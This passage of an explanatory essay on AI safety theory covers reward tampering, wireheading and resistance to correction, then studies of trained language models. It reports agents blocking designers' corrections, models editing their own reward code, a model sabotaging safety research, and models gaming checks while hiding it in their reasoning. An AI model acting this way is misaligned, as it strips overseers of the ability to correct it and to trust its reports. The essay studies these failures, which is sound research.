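One of Hibbard's examples works like a lamp that is randomly set to on or off every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the lamp's next state. If it watches the lamp, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to control what it sees, it loses track of the lamp and averages 0.5. The box could make the lamp appear to match every guess, but the agent's utility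 depends on the lamp's actual state, so it leaves the box alone.

Hibbard shows this for only two examples. In both, the environment is partly random, which gives the agent a reason to keep watching. If it could predict the lamp perfectly, it would lose nothing by looking away. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. For a goal like "John Smith is healthy", something in the learned model must correspond to John Smith and to health.

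*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short defence of the approach, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model. It argues that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures, such as trying to dry your hair with a pistol. This is a good argument about gross errors, but an agent could be competent at almost everything and still have a slightly wrong idea of what counts as health.

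### Causal influence diagrams

Hibbard's examples cover only two environments. To analyse a design more generally, we can draw a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph that Richens and Everitt used in their theorem about world models. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the utilities it maximizes, and circles are all other variables. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the variable it comes from may affect the one it points to. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the variable it comes from when making that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

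Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply this to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn:

posts → opinions → clicks.

Suppose angry users click on five posts a day, calm users click on two, and the system's best policy is to show posts that make people angry. If the posts stayed the same but no longer made the user angry, clicks would fall from five to two. The system therefore has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood, meaning that controlling the mood is a way of getting utility.

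The main theorem about these incentives is that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive on a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. An incentive is ruled out if no path leads from the decision to X, because the agent can't affect X, or if none leads from X to a utility, because the agent gains nothing by affecting it. When the path is complete, some choice of probabilities and utilities creates an incentive, but others may not.

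Designers could remove the path through opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer raise the system's score. This works only if the predictions don't already include the effects of earlier posts on the user.

The diagrams can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and whoever draws one has to know what affects what. An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether control over a variable would make a difference to optimal policies.

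### Two kinds of tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to separate two problems. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the information that the program receives. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use that bug to set its own score. A self-driving car that exploited a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appeared to have arrived would be tampering with the function's inputs.

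The definition excludes agents that exploit a badly chosen reward function. If a robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up, it might empty its bin onto the floor and start again. That is a problem with the function, and removing the incentive to tamper wouldn't solve it.

An ordinary MDP can't represent tampering, because nothing in it marks one part of the world as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues add a variable for the function in force at each step, and another for the function that the designers intended. The diagram then has two kinds of path from an action to a later reward:

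- action → state of the world → reward
- action → later reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to use only paths of the first kind, but an agent that maximizes the reward it receives may use either.

### Scoring plans by the present reward function

Suppose an agent has three steps. Collecting diamonds earns 1 point per step, for a total of 3. The agent could instead spend the first step rewriting its reward function to give 10 points per step for collecting rocks, then collect rocks for the other two steps. The table compares three ways of scoring these plans.

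| How the agent scores a plan | Collect diamonds | Rewrite the function first |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | 3 | 20 |
| By its present function, assuming it will go on collecting diamonds | 3 | 2 |
| By its present function, foreseeing that it will collect rocks | 3 | 0 |

The only agent that rewrites its reward function is the one that scores plans by the reward it will receive. The others have the same opportunity and may be just as intelligent. But they score plans with their current function, which gives no points for rocks, so better planning would only help them find more diamonds.

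Everitt and colleagues call this design current-reward-function optimization, and suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it. Let S(t) be the state at step t, and Θ(t) the reward function in force at that step. A standard agent planning at step k maximizes the sum of R(S(t); Θ(t)) over later steps, so each future reward function scores the state at its own step. Current-reward-function optimization replaces Θ(t) with Θ(k), so the function in force at step k scores the whole plan. The agent can't tamper with Θ(k), because that function is already in place when the agent decides.

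The agent also needs to apply the function to situations it only imagines, whereas a standard agent receives a number after each action. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in a small grid where agents collect rocks or diamonds and can push a word that determines which of them earns reward. The grid had more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks, but an agent that used its current function did not. The standard agent earned more reward but collected far fewer diamonds. The researchers expect that most agents that plan with a model could adopt the design fairly easily, but that agents without one would be harder to convert.

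### Foresight and resistance to correction

The two agents that leave their reward function alone behave differently when someone else wants to change it. Suppose the designers realize they need rocks, and will replace the reward function after the first step unless the agent spends that step blocking them.

If the agent with foresight lets the designers correct its reward function, it expects to collect one diamond and then rocks for two steps, which its current function scores as 1. If it blocks the correction, it can still collect diamonds for two steps, which scores 2, so it blocks it. The agent that ignores later changes expects 3 points from carrying on and 2 from blocking, so it carries on. The designers then change its function, and it starts collecting rocks.

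A standard agent's choice depends on how many points the new function gives. If rocks will be worth 1 point per step, the agent expects 3 points from allowing the change and 2 from blocking it, so it allows the change. If they will be worth only a quarter of a point per step, it expects 1.5 points from allowing the change, so it blocks the change.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals. That argument applies to an agent that foresees changes to its reward function, but not to one that plans as though the function will never change. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent walks past a user, which corrects it to reward diamonds. The agent with foresight avoids the user and collects rocks. The other agent walks past the user and then collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

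But an agent that ignores changes to its function may cause one by accident. Suppose a lever on the way to the diamonds switches the function to rocks, and pressing it takes no extra time. The agent that ignores changes expects 3 points whether or not it presses the lever, so it may press it and spend the other two steps on rocks. The agent with foresight expects only 1 point if it presses the lever, so it avoids the lever.

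In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that an agent with foresight changes itself only in ways that are harmless by its original utility function, while an agent without foresight may damage itself through indifference. They recommended foresight, although they noted that such an agent would resist correction if its original function was wrong. The 2021 paper leaves the choice open because it depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting users change it. Letting users change it seems more important to me, because designers often get reward functions wrong, and because people can guard a function against accidents much more easily than they can overcome a capable agent's resistance.

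Designers might make this choice without noticing. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values an action as if the agent will choose the best actions afterwards. SARSA, another algorithm, learns from what the agent actually does next. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes, while some versions of SARSA allow for them.

These results also rely on assumptions that correspond to missing arrows in the diagrams:

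- **The function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- **The function is uninformative.** Its changes reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.
- **The function scores only states of the world.** It doesn't assign any value to what later reward functions will be.

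Under all these assumptions, the agent with foresight has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. The agent that ignores later changes has no reason to influence it at all. This second result holds even without the assumption about information, because that agent plans as if it will never see the later functions. It could still interfere with a correction as a side effect of another action, such as blocking a doorway with rocks.

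### Rewards based on beliefs

An agent that uses its present reward function can still tamper with the function's inputs. Suppose an agent has three steps, and its function gives 1 point per step for each diamond that a camera shows in a goal area. The agent could spend the first step taping a picture of ten diamonds over the lens. The unchanged function would then give it 10 points in each of the other two steps, for a total of 20. Ring and Orseau made a similar point in 2011, noting that Schmidhuber's design wouldn't keep an agent from using the delusion box.

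In principle, a reward function could solve this by making reward depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If a fixed list of moves reliably completes the task, the function could give reward only while the agent follows that list. But anyone who knew the right moves could simply program the agent to make them.

A more practical solution develops Hibbard's idea by basing the reward function on the agent's belief about the state of the world instead of the camera image. An agent that tapes a picture over its lens knows that there are no new diamonds, so the picture earns nothing. Taping it would leave time to earn at most 2 points from real diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds from the start and earns 3.

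Suppose an agent's predictive model represents the belief that a diamond is probably in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old representation would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to keep its predictive model unchanged, which could mean resisting improvements to its own understanding. An agent that ignores future changes to the model has no such reason, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model is private.

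The function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets and adopt those instead. Observations must sometimes reveal the truth, too. If nobody could ever remove the picture from the lens, training a model only to predict camera images would give it no incentive to keep track of the real diamonds.

Designers can combine the two methods by having the agent apply its current reward function to its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, such an agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering if it also ignores later changes to the reward function. They leave open how to find a good reward function and how to build practical algorithms that follow these principles.

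### When the agent influences what it learns

Designers often can't write down the right reward function, so they have the agent learn it from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximizing it. Such an agent scores a plan by the reward function it will have learned by the end. If it can influence what it learns, it is in much the same position as the standard agent that could rewrite its reward function.

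The main example is a child who asks one of their parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker scores 10 on the banker's reward function, while becoming a doctor scores only 1 on the doctor's. The type of learning process depends on what the child expects the parents to answer.

| What the child expects | Type of process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask |
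| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Neither choice makes "banker" more likely, but the choice can still change the answer |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking only reveals a fact that was already settled |

Formally, let P(h | π) be the probability that policy π leads to the complete history h, and let P(R | h) be the probability the learning process then gives to reward function R. The process is unriggable if

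Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R,

summed over all histories and reward functions, is the same for every policy, and stays so whatever the agent has already observed. In other words, the agent can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. An uninfluenceable process meets a stronger condition, that the correct function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent discovers but can't change.

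A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse according to every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by one point, whichever function is correct. The child in the table's first row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes this kind of sacrifice when the process is unriggable, but that for every riggable process, it does so under some relabelling of the reward functions.

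An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to get the reward when its opponent wins instead. Either way, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for losing.

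Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a grid version of the career example, in which the agent loses 0.1 points per step and the mother's answer counts as correct. When both parents would answer "doctor", the agent avoided asking either. It could then stay undecided and go straight for the money, which it valued at 4.9 points. Its true score was −0.1, while an agent that acted on what the mother would have answered scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points on average, but its true average was 2.45.

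Their remedy is to have the agent maximize the function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In their analogy, an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to maximize what someone would have written had nobody switched it on.

Everitt and colleagues include this remedy among their designs, along with agents that treat users' feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. Both kinds of agent can plan for what they may learn later, unlike an agent that ignores future changes. Under assumptions like those above, their only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses a fitness tracker to draw a similar distinction. A system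 might alter the tracker's firmware to get better information, or alter the user's physical activity because that activity affects utility directly. Seeking information is usually harmless, but an agent might interrogate its users forcefully to get it.

These designs may also fail to accept a correction. An agent that treats feedback as evidence will ignore an update that it mistakenly considers uninformative. An agent that follows the envelope rule may ignore an update that its designers would not have made if the agent had followed the harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores possible changes to the learning process.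 If the learning went wrong, designers could replace the process with one that always returns the present reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

The claim that any sufficiently capable reward-maximizing agent will seize its reward therefore rests on an assumption about the agent's design. Capability affects whether an agent can find a way to tamper, but whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it scores its plans. If developers train a system instead of specifying it directly, how it scores plans, and whether it values reward at all, depends on what training produces.

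## Whether trained systems fit the reward-tampering models

The agents in the last section maximize reward because their designers defined them that way, but developers train neural networks instead of writing goals into them. To apply a model of reward tampering to a trained system, we therefore have to list the model's assumptions and check whether the system meets them.

### Six assumptions about tampering

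Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne set out such a list in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), and Cohen explains it in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward. Everything the AI has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera reads. The AI can test this by putting paper with a different number in front of the lens. It will learn that only the camera's number matters, and its best plan will then be to control what the camera sees.

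| Assumption | What it concerns | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | The agent | A system that only repeats what worked in training |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | The agent | An agent that assumes the worst about anything untested |
| 3. It doesn't start out strongly biased towards the hypothesis its designers intended | The agent and its situation | A chess program, for which "winning earns reward" is much simpler than any theory about computers on Earth |
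| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs little | The world and how far ahead the agent plans | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control over its reward | The world | An agent sealed in a room, with no way to affect anything outside |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest if winning is possible | The agent compared with people | An agent no more skilled than the people guarding it |

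Assumptions 3 and 4 partly make up for each other. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points per step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and testing the hypotheses means giving up one step's reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of q and cares about the next T steps, the test is worthwhile when 0.4qT > 0.6, or qT > 1.5. If q is 1%, the agent needs to care about more than 150 steps, and if q is one in a billion, more than 1.5 billion steps. An agent that cares about only five steps won't run the test unless q is above 30%.

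This calculation assumes that the agent can keep control of the camera, which assumptions 5 and 6 address. According to *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's summary in The Conversation, more energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people will damage the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

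The magic box's number is correct by definition, so a badly chosen reward can't be the explanation, but the number still has to reach the agent through some physical process. Training the agent with examples of covered lenses might not help. If the operators press a button to cancel the reward whenever paper covers the lens, the camera hypothesis becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits the data.

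### How reward changes a policy

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that a system trained on reward will want reward. The argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to high reward.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to put a piece of rubbish in a bin or walk past it. Let θ be the log odds of using the bin, so θ starts at 0, and let p be the probability, which starts at 0.5. If the robot uses the bin and gets a reward of r, a simple policy-gradient algorithm increases θ by

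αr(1 − p),

where α is the learning rate. With α and r both equal to 1, θ rises to 0.5 and p to 62%. The reward affects the size of the update, but the robot never has to observe it or represent it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the action. If the robot was recognizing rubbish and moving it towards the bin, those are the habits that grow.

Turner disputes the objection that training should produce systems that aim for reward because it selects for high reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in bins. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet most people care more about other things. A robot that already cares about rubbish also has a reason to leave its reward button alone, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead.

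Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and inefficient training process. It can only select on lives that people actually live, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in imagined situations, including ones where a former proxy for reward no longer tracks it. This is a good reason not to rely on the comparison with evolution, but only for training that uses such a model well.

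### What the system represents as its objective

Cohen and Turner agree that a robot that only wants rubbish in bins won't tamper with its reward. Cohen would describe the robot as convinced that reward comes from putting rubbish in bins, so it violates assumption 3. They disagree about what a capable trained system will represent as its objective. Turner expects it to be something that accompanied reward in training. Cohen expects the system to remain uncertain about its objective and to treat some of its observations as evidence about it.

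Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to watch the score in the first few attempts to learn what earns points. A personal assistant might treat "perfect, that's great" as the same kind of signal. These signals reach the agent through a physical process that the agent could interfere with.

The coin-collecting agent, which kept running to the right after experimenters moved the coin, shows what happens without this kind of learning. Cohen thinks an advanced agent would try the more plausible goal first and change its behaviour if no reward came. But an agent can't do this if it stops receiving rewards after training, as many deployed systems do. Cohen's argument is therefore strongest for systems that keep learning from rewards while they work.

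A language model can also learn what to do from written instructions. Levine describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face because another AI agent had given it to them. Their immediate goal came from text rather than from reward.

Reward is clearly the objective in some designs, such as an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that the same is true of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that AIXI resembles the systems people train.

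Turner has also revised part of the argument. In 2022, Turner thought an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still doesn't expect it.

### Tampering after training on easier tricks

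Developers use "reward hacking" to mean both tampering with reward and gaming a task. For example, a model games a task when it writes a program that returns the answers a test expects without calculating them. Gaming is common in language models, but a model can earn reward this way without having reward as a goal.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that learns to game its tasks will go on to tamper with its own reward. They trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it hadn't trained on, in which it could edit the code for its own reward. It edited that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

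This was real tampering, and nobody had trained the model to do it. But a model whose main goal was reward should have taken such an obvious opportunity much more often. The result fits a habit of gaming that occasionally extends to new situations. It also shows why these tests need many trials, since a test with 100 attempts has a 90% chance of missing a model that tampers once in 1,000.

But a low rate of tampering doesn't refute Cohen's argument. Cohen expects people to switch off an agent that tampers visibly, so an agent that plans far ahead should behave well until it can secure its reward permanently. Cohen and Turner both predict that, until then, capable agents will rarely tamper where people can see it.

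### Misbehaviour that spreads from gaming

Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), used tasks from the company's real training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to game coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks where those tricks worked. As it learned to use them, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project about 12% of the time.

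Sabotaging safety research earned the model no reward, and the model had not practised it, so the study doesn't show that the model was pursuing reward or repeating a simple habit. One remedy was to tell the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. It still gamed them, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. The rewarded actions were the same in both cases, so the spread of misbehaviour seems to have depended on what those actions implied about the kind of system the model was. Neither Cohen's six assumptions nor Turner's rubbish-collecting robot includes such an effect.

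### Gaming that depends on who is checking

*Why do models task game* investigates the motives of more recent models. In one test, a model has to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they look. It is supposed to submit its work only if it succeeds, but the automatic check is broken. In 2 of 77 runs, DeepSeek v4 Pro met the time limit by changing the charts, noted in its written reasoning that the check wouldn't detect this, and submitted the work anyway. In one of these runs, it had an honest version that took 224 milliseconds but submitted one that took about 143, although only 7.7% of the output matched the original.

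Further tests showed that this model's gaming depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points, so the gaming was more than a fixed habit. But these results don't show that the model wants reward, because a model that wants people to think it has succeeded would also adjust its behavior to who is checking.

Some of the evidence counts against the idea that the models seek reward. Several models went on improving their work after being told that the task was closed and needed no more work. An agent that cared only about its score would have had no reason to continue, unless it doubted what it had been told. DeepSeek v4 Pro also used rough calculations to persuade itself that it might have succeeded. Across many models, those that cheated more on tasks were also more likely to invent an answer when asked about fictional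 software. This could reflect a general tendency to bluff, though the post notes that the two behaviors might share another cause, such as the developers' priorities.

### Google's evidence from training

Researchers may not be able to find out a model's motives by reading its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which training also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of gaming in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with gaming became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of gaming that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

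If the 26% rise means 26% more cases of gaming, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned cases rose from 11 to 46 while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80, so anyone counting only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence for Turner's account of what reward does. Training can make a model mention gaming less just by reinforcing reasoning that doesn't mention it, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

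### Telling the motives apart

A better test would separate outcomes that normally occur together in training, such as reward and task completion. Turner would say a system wants reward if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner suggests a threshold of more than 70% of choices across varied tasks, provided that nobody has told the system to maximize reward or specifically trained it to do so. Varying who sees the work would help to distinguish the other motives.

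| Situation | If it wants reward | If it repeats rewarded shortcuts | If it wants to look successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user will read its report, but nothing will score it | It has no reason to cheat | It cheats as before | It cheats as before |
| A program will score it, but nobody will see the work or the score | It cheats | It cheats as before | It has no reason to cheat |
| It can raise its score only in a way unlike anything in training | It does so | It ignores the opportunity | It does so if someone will see the score |

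These predictions apply only if the model believes what the researchers tell it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* warns that models increasingly recognize tests. Its tests use coding tasks in real research software, without artificial weaknesses, and check for actions that a model would have no reason to take if it were just doing its job. This setup is more believable, but it gives the researchers less freedom to vary one thing at a time.

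The evidence so far supports the claim that training can teach language models to game their tasks, and that the effects can spread beyond those tasks. It doesn't show that any of these models has reward as its main goal. For trained systems, the claim that a capable enough agent will seize its reward channel therefore depends on whether training produces systems that treat a score, or some other signal they could control, as the ultimate standard for what they should do.

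## When to formalize an argument and how to review the result

The arguments about power-seeking and reward tampering began with ideal agents, and both turned out to depend on how closely trained systems resemble those agents. Researchers disagree about whether proving results about ideal agents first is worthwhile.

### Turner and Ngo on ideal agents

Turner's advice for a hard problem was to relax it by dropping constraints until you reach a version that is still a little confusing but that you can make progress on. Analysing instrumental convergence in every computable environment was too hard, so he started with small, deterministic Markov decision processes. He planned to find out what optimal agents do there, then add back the features of the real world that matter.

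In an online exchange with Turner, Richard Ngo objected that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. The best possible brain for human reproduction would probably contain huge amounts of knowledge at birth, but this doesn't help anyone predict what people do. Similarly, if a robot can reach more rooms by entering a six-digit code, the optimal policy enters the right code on the first try, because the policy that does so earns the most. A real robot would have to guess, and at ten seconds per guess it would take nearly two months on average to find the right code among the million possibilities.

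Turner replied that some training algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy, so anyone whose safety plan fails at the optimum should have a good explanation of why training will stop short of it. Ngo answered that these proofs don't cover the neural networks developers use. Turner also compared the theory to a physics problem that starts by treating a cow as a sphere and then corrects for whatever matters. Ngo thought an optimal policy was more like a cheat sheet than a skill, so studying one meant studying something else entirely, just as a model that works only for a cow of infinite weight would predict a black hole.

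Turner's best reply was that we can often predict what a capable agent won't do. Nobody knows how Garry Kasparov will open a game of chess, but he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that avoiding shutdown serves most goals, a capable agent can see it too. Ngo answered that the goals agents learn may be very different from the reward functions in the theorems. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes.

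Turner later wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to Ngo was "a serious error" that made Turner's work much less useful. Turner still finds the theorems interesting as results about utility functions inside an agent, but not as results about optimal policies for a reward function.

The later theorems suggest that each of them was right about a different idealization. Turner and Tadepalli showed that keeping options open still serves most goals without the assumption of optimality, much as Turner had hoped. But they had no comparable way to replace the assumption about which goals agents have, and a forecast depends on that assumption. Proving the ideal case first is therefore most useful when the researcher already knows which assumption to drop next and has some idea how. Better training may also bring systems closer to the optimum, which would make behaviour there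 matter more.

An argument can also drop too many assumptions. Gallow's results show that very little about dangerous power-seeking follows from almost no assumptions about an agent's desires. This casts doubt on the view, which Thorstad notes many people held, that the argument from power-seeking needs few assumptions about what artificial agents are like. Thorstad thinks the argument may need further premises about a system's architecture, how it learns and its training environment. A reviewer should be suspicious when a frightening forecast seems to follow from premises that nobody would dispute.

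### Choosing between a definition, a theorem and an experiment

*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* says some people make the mistake of never turning their abstract ideas into anything definite, while others do so too early and adopt whatever definition is at hand. *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* warns that researchers may then prefer the inaccurate formal version and forget the informal idea behind it. The power-seeking theorems carry this risk because their definition of seeking power includes walking into a corridor.

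| Form | Main cost | What it can settle | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition alone | Thinking of cases that might break it | Whether two people are making the same claim | It replaces the original idea with one that is easier to state |
| Theorem | Finding the right statement and proving it | What follows from the hypotheses | Readers remember the conclusion and forget the hypotheses |
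| Experiment | Training or testing many systems and ruling out other explanations | Whether those systems meet a hypothesis | Readers apply the result to very different systems |

A definition is usually the best thing to formalize first, because it may show that the dispute is only about a word. The next step depends on which premise people doubt. Levine discusses networks that learn problems like clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers found that some of these networks treat numbers roughly as angles and add the angles. Mathematicians can prove that this method gives the right answers, but only experiments can show that trained networks use it. A better proof would therefore not help someone who doubts that the networks use this method.

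### What cheap proof changes

AI systems now prove hard theorems quickly and cheaply. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. AI systems also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic used a team of AI agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

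The checker confirms that a statement follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what someone meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The faulty version is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

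Someone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement, because the statement is false. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Levine's tool for proving inequalities has this problem. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether x² ≥ x for every number x ≥ 0, but the formal statement covers only whole numbers. The proof will succeed, although the intended claim fails at x = 0.5.

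Readers also have to check that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it does.

Checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. Lean's developers have since patched it. A checker bug is less worrying than a bad definition, because one repair protects everyone who uses the checker.

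In alignment theory, a natural latent is a variable that captures what several observations have in common, much as the temperature of a room explains why two thermometers agree. John Wentworth and David Lorell once thought they had proved that if a latent involving chance works approximately, some latent without chance works too, with a total error at most 9 times as large. Two other researchers found a flaw in the proof. After about a month of work with AI systems, Lorell announced a Lean proof with a factor of 1,771 in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026). Readers and their AI systems soon reduced the factor to less than 7.

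One reader had already written a formal statement of the theorem by hand, and used Lorell's proof to prove that version too. This is much better evidence that the statement is right than approval from more AI systems. Another reader extended the theorem to any number of observations, then realized that the proof covered a weaker kind of latent than intended. With three thermometers, for example, the proof covered latents that you can work out from any two readings, but the reader wanted latents that you can work out from any one. The reader later proved the stronger version.

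When proofs take little effort, it is also easier to test a theorem's hypotheses by changing them. A reader of Lorell's post wanted to limit one kind of error separately, instead of only the total, and an AI model produced a counterexample. AI can also find gaps in older work. Levine describes how a model that was checking an open problem found a gap in a published theorem about when programs that read each other's code will cooperate. Andrew Critch, the theorem's author, then corrected its hypothesis.

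Long machine-written proofs are hard to learn from. Philipp Seidel discovered uniform convergence by studying Cauchy's proof, whereas Lorell declined even to write out the new proof in prose. But a proof that passes a sound checker can't rely on an unstated premise. Any hidden assumption must be in the definitions or in the claim that the theorem applies to real systems, so reviewers should spend most of their time checking those.

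*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal, would have a person write the definitions and statements and leave most of the proofs to AI. Its author has seen an AI system change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. Its smaller budget is $3,500 a month, only $200 of it for AI. The proposal also includes sanity checks, simple facts that should follow if a definition is right. A check for Conant and Ashby's theorem might be that a regulator that ignores the system isn't a model of it. The thermostat that draws cellar air every day would have failed this check.

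According to the proposal, theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. One of Levine's open problems is an example of a well-posed question about agency. It concerns Richens and Everitt's method for recovering an agent's world model, which assumes that an experimenter can find out the agent's exact policy. In practice, an experimenter sees one action at a time. Suppose the garden robot covers the plants 45% of the time just below its switching point and 55% just above it. Telling these rates apart would take a few hundred evenings at each setting. The problem is to determine how many experiments are enough to recover the model to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. An answer would make Richens and Everitt's theorem easier to apply to real agents.

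### Eight questions for a reviewer

| Question | Sign that something went wrong | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited theorem prove the claim? | The argument relies on the theorem's title | Conant and Ashby's theorem counts a constant response as a model |
| Do the hypotheses already contain the conclusion? | An axiom is as controversial as the claim | The complete class theorem puts outcomes on one scale, so it can't show that agents will have complete preferences |
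| Does the claim exclude anything? | An obviously irrelevant system satisfies it | The twitching robot maximizes a utility function |
| What are we counting, and with what weights? | Regrouping the possibilities changes the answer | Counting functions predicts overfitting, while counting programs doesn't |
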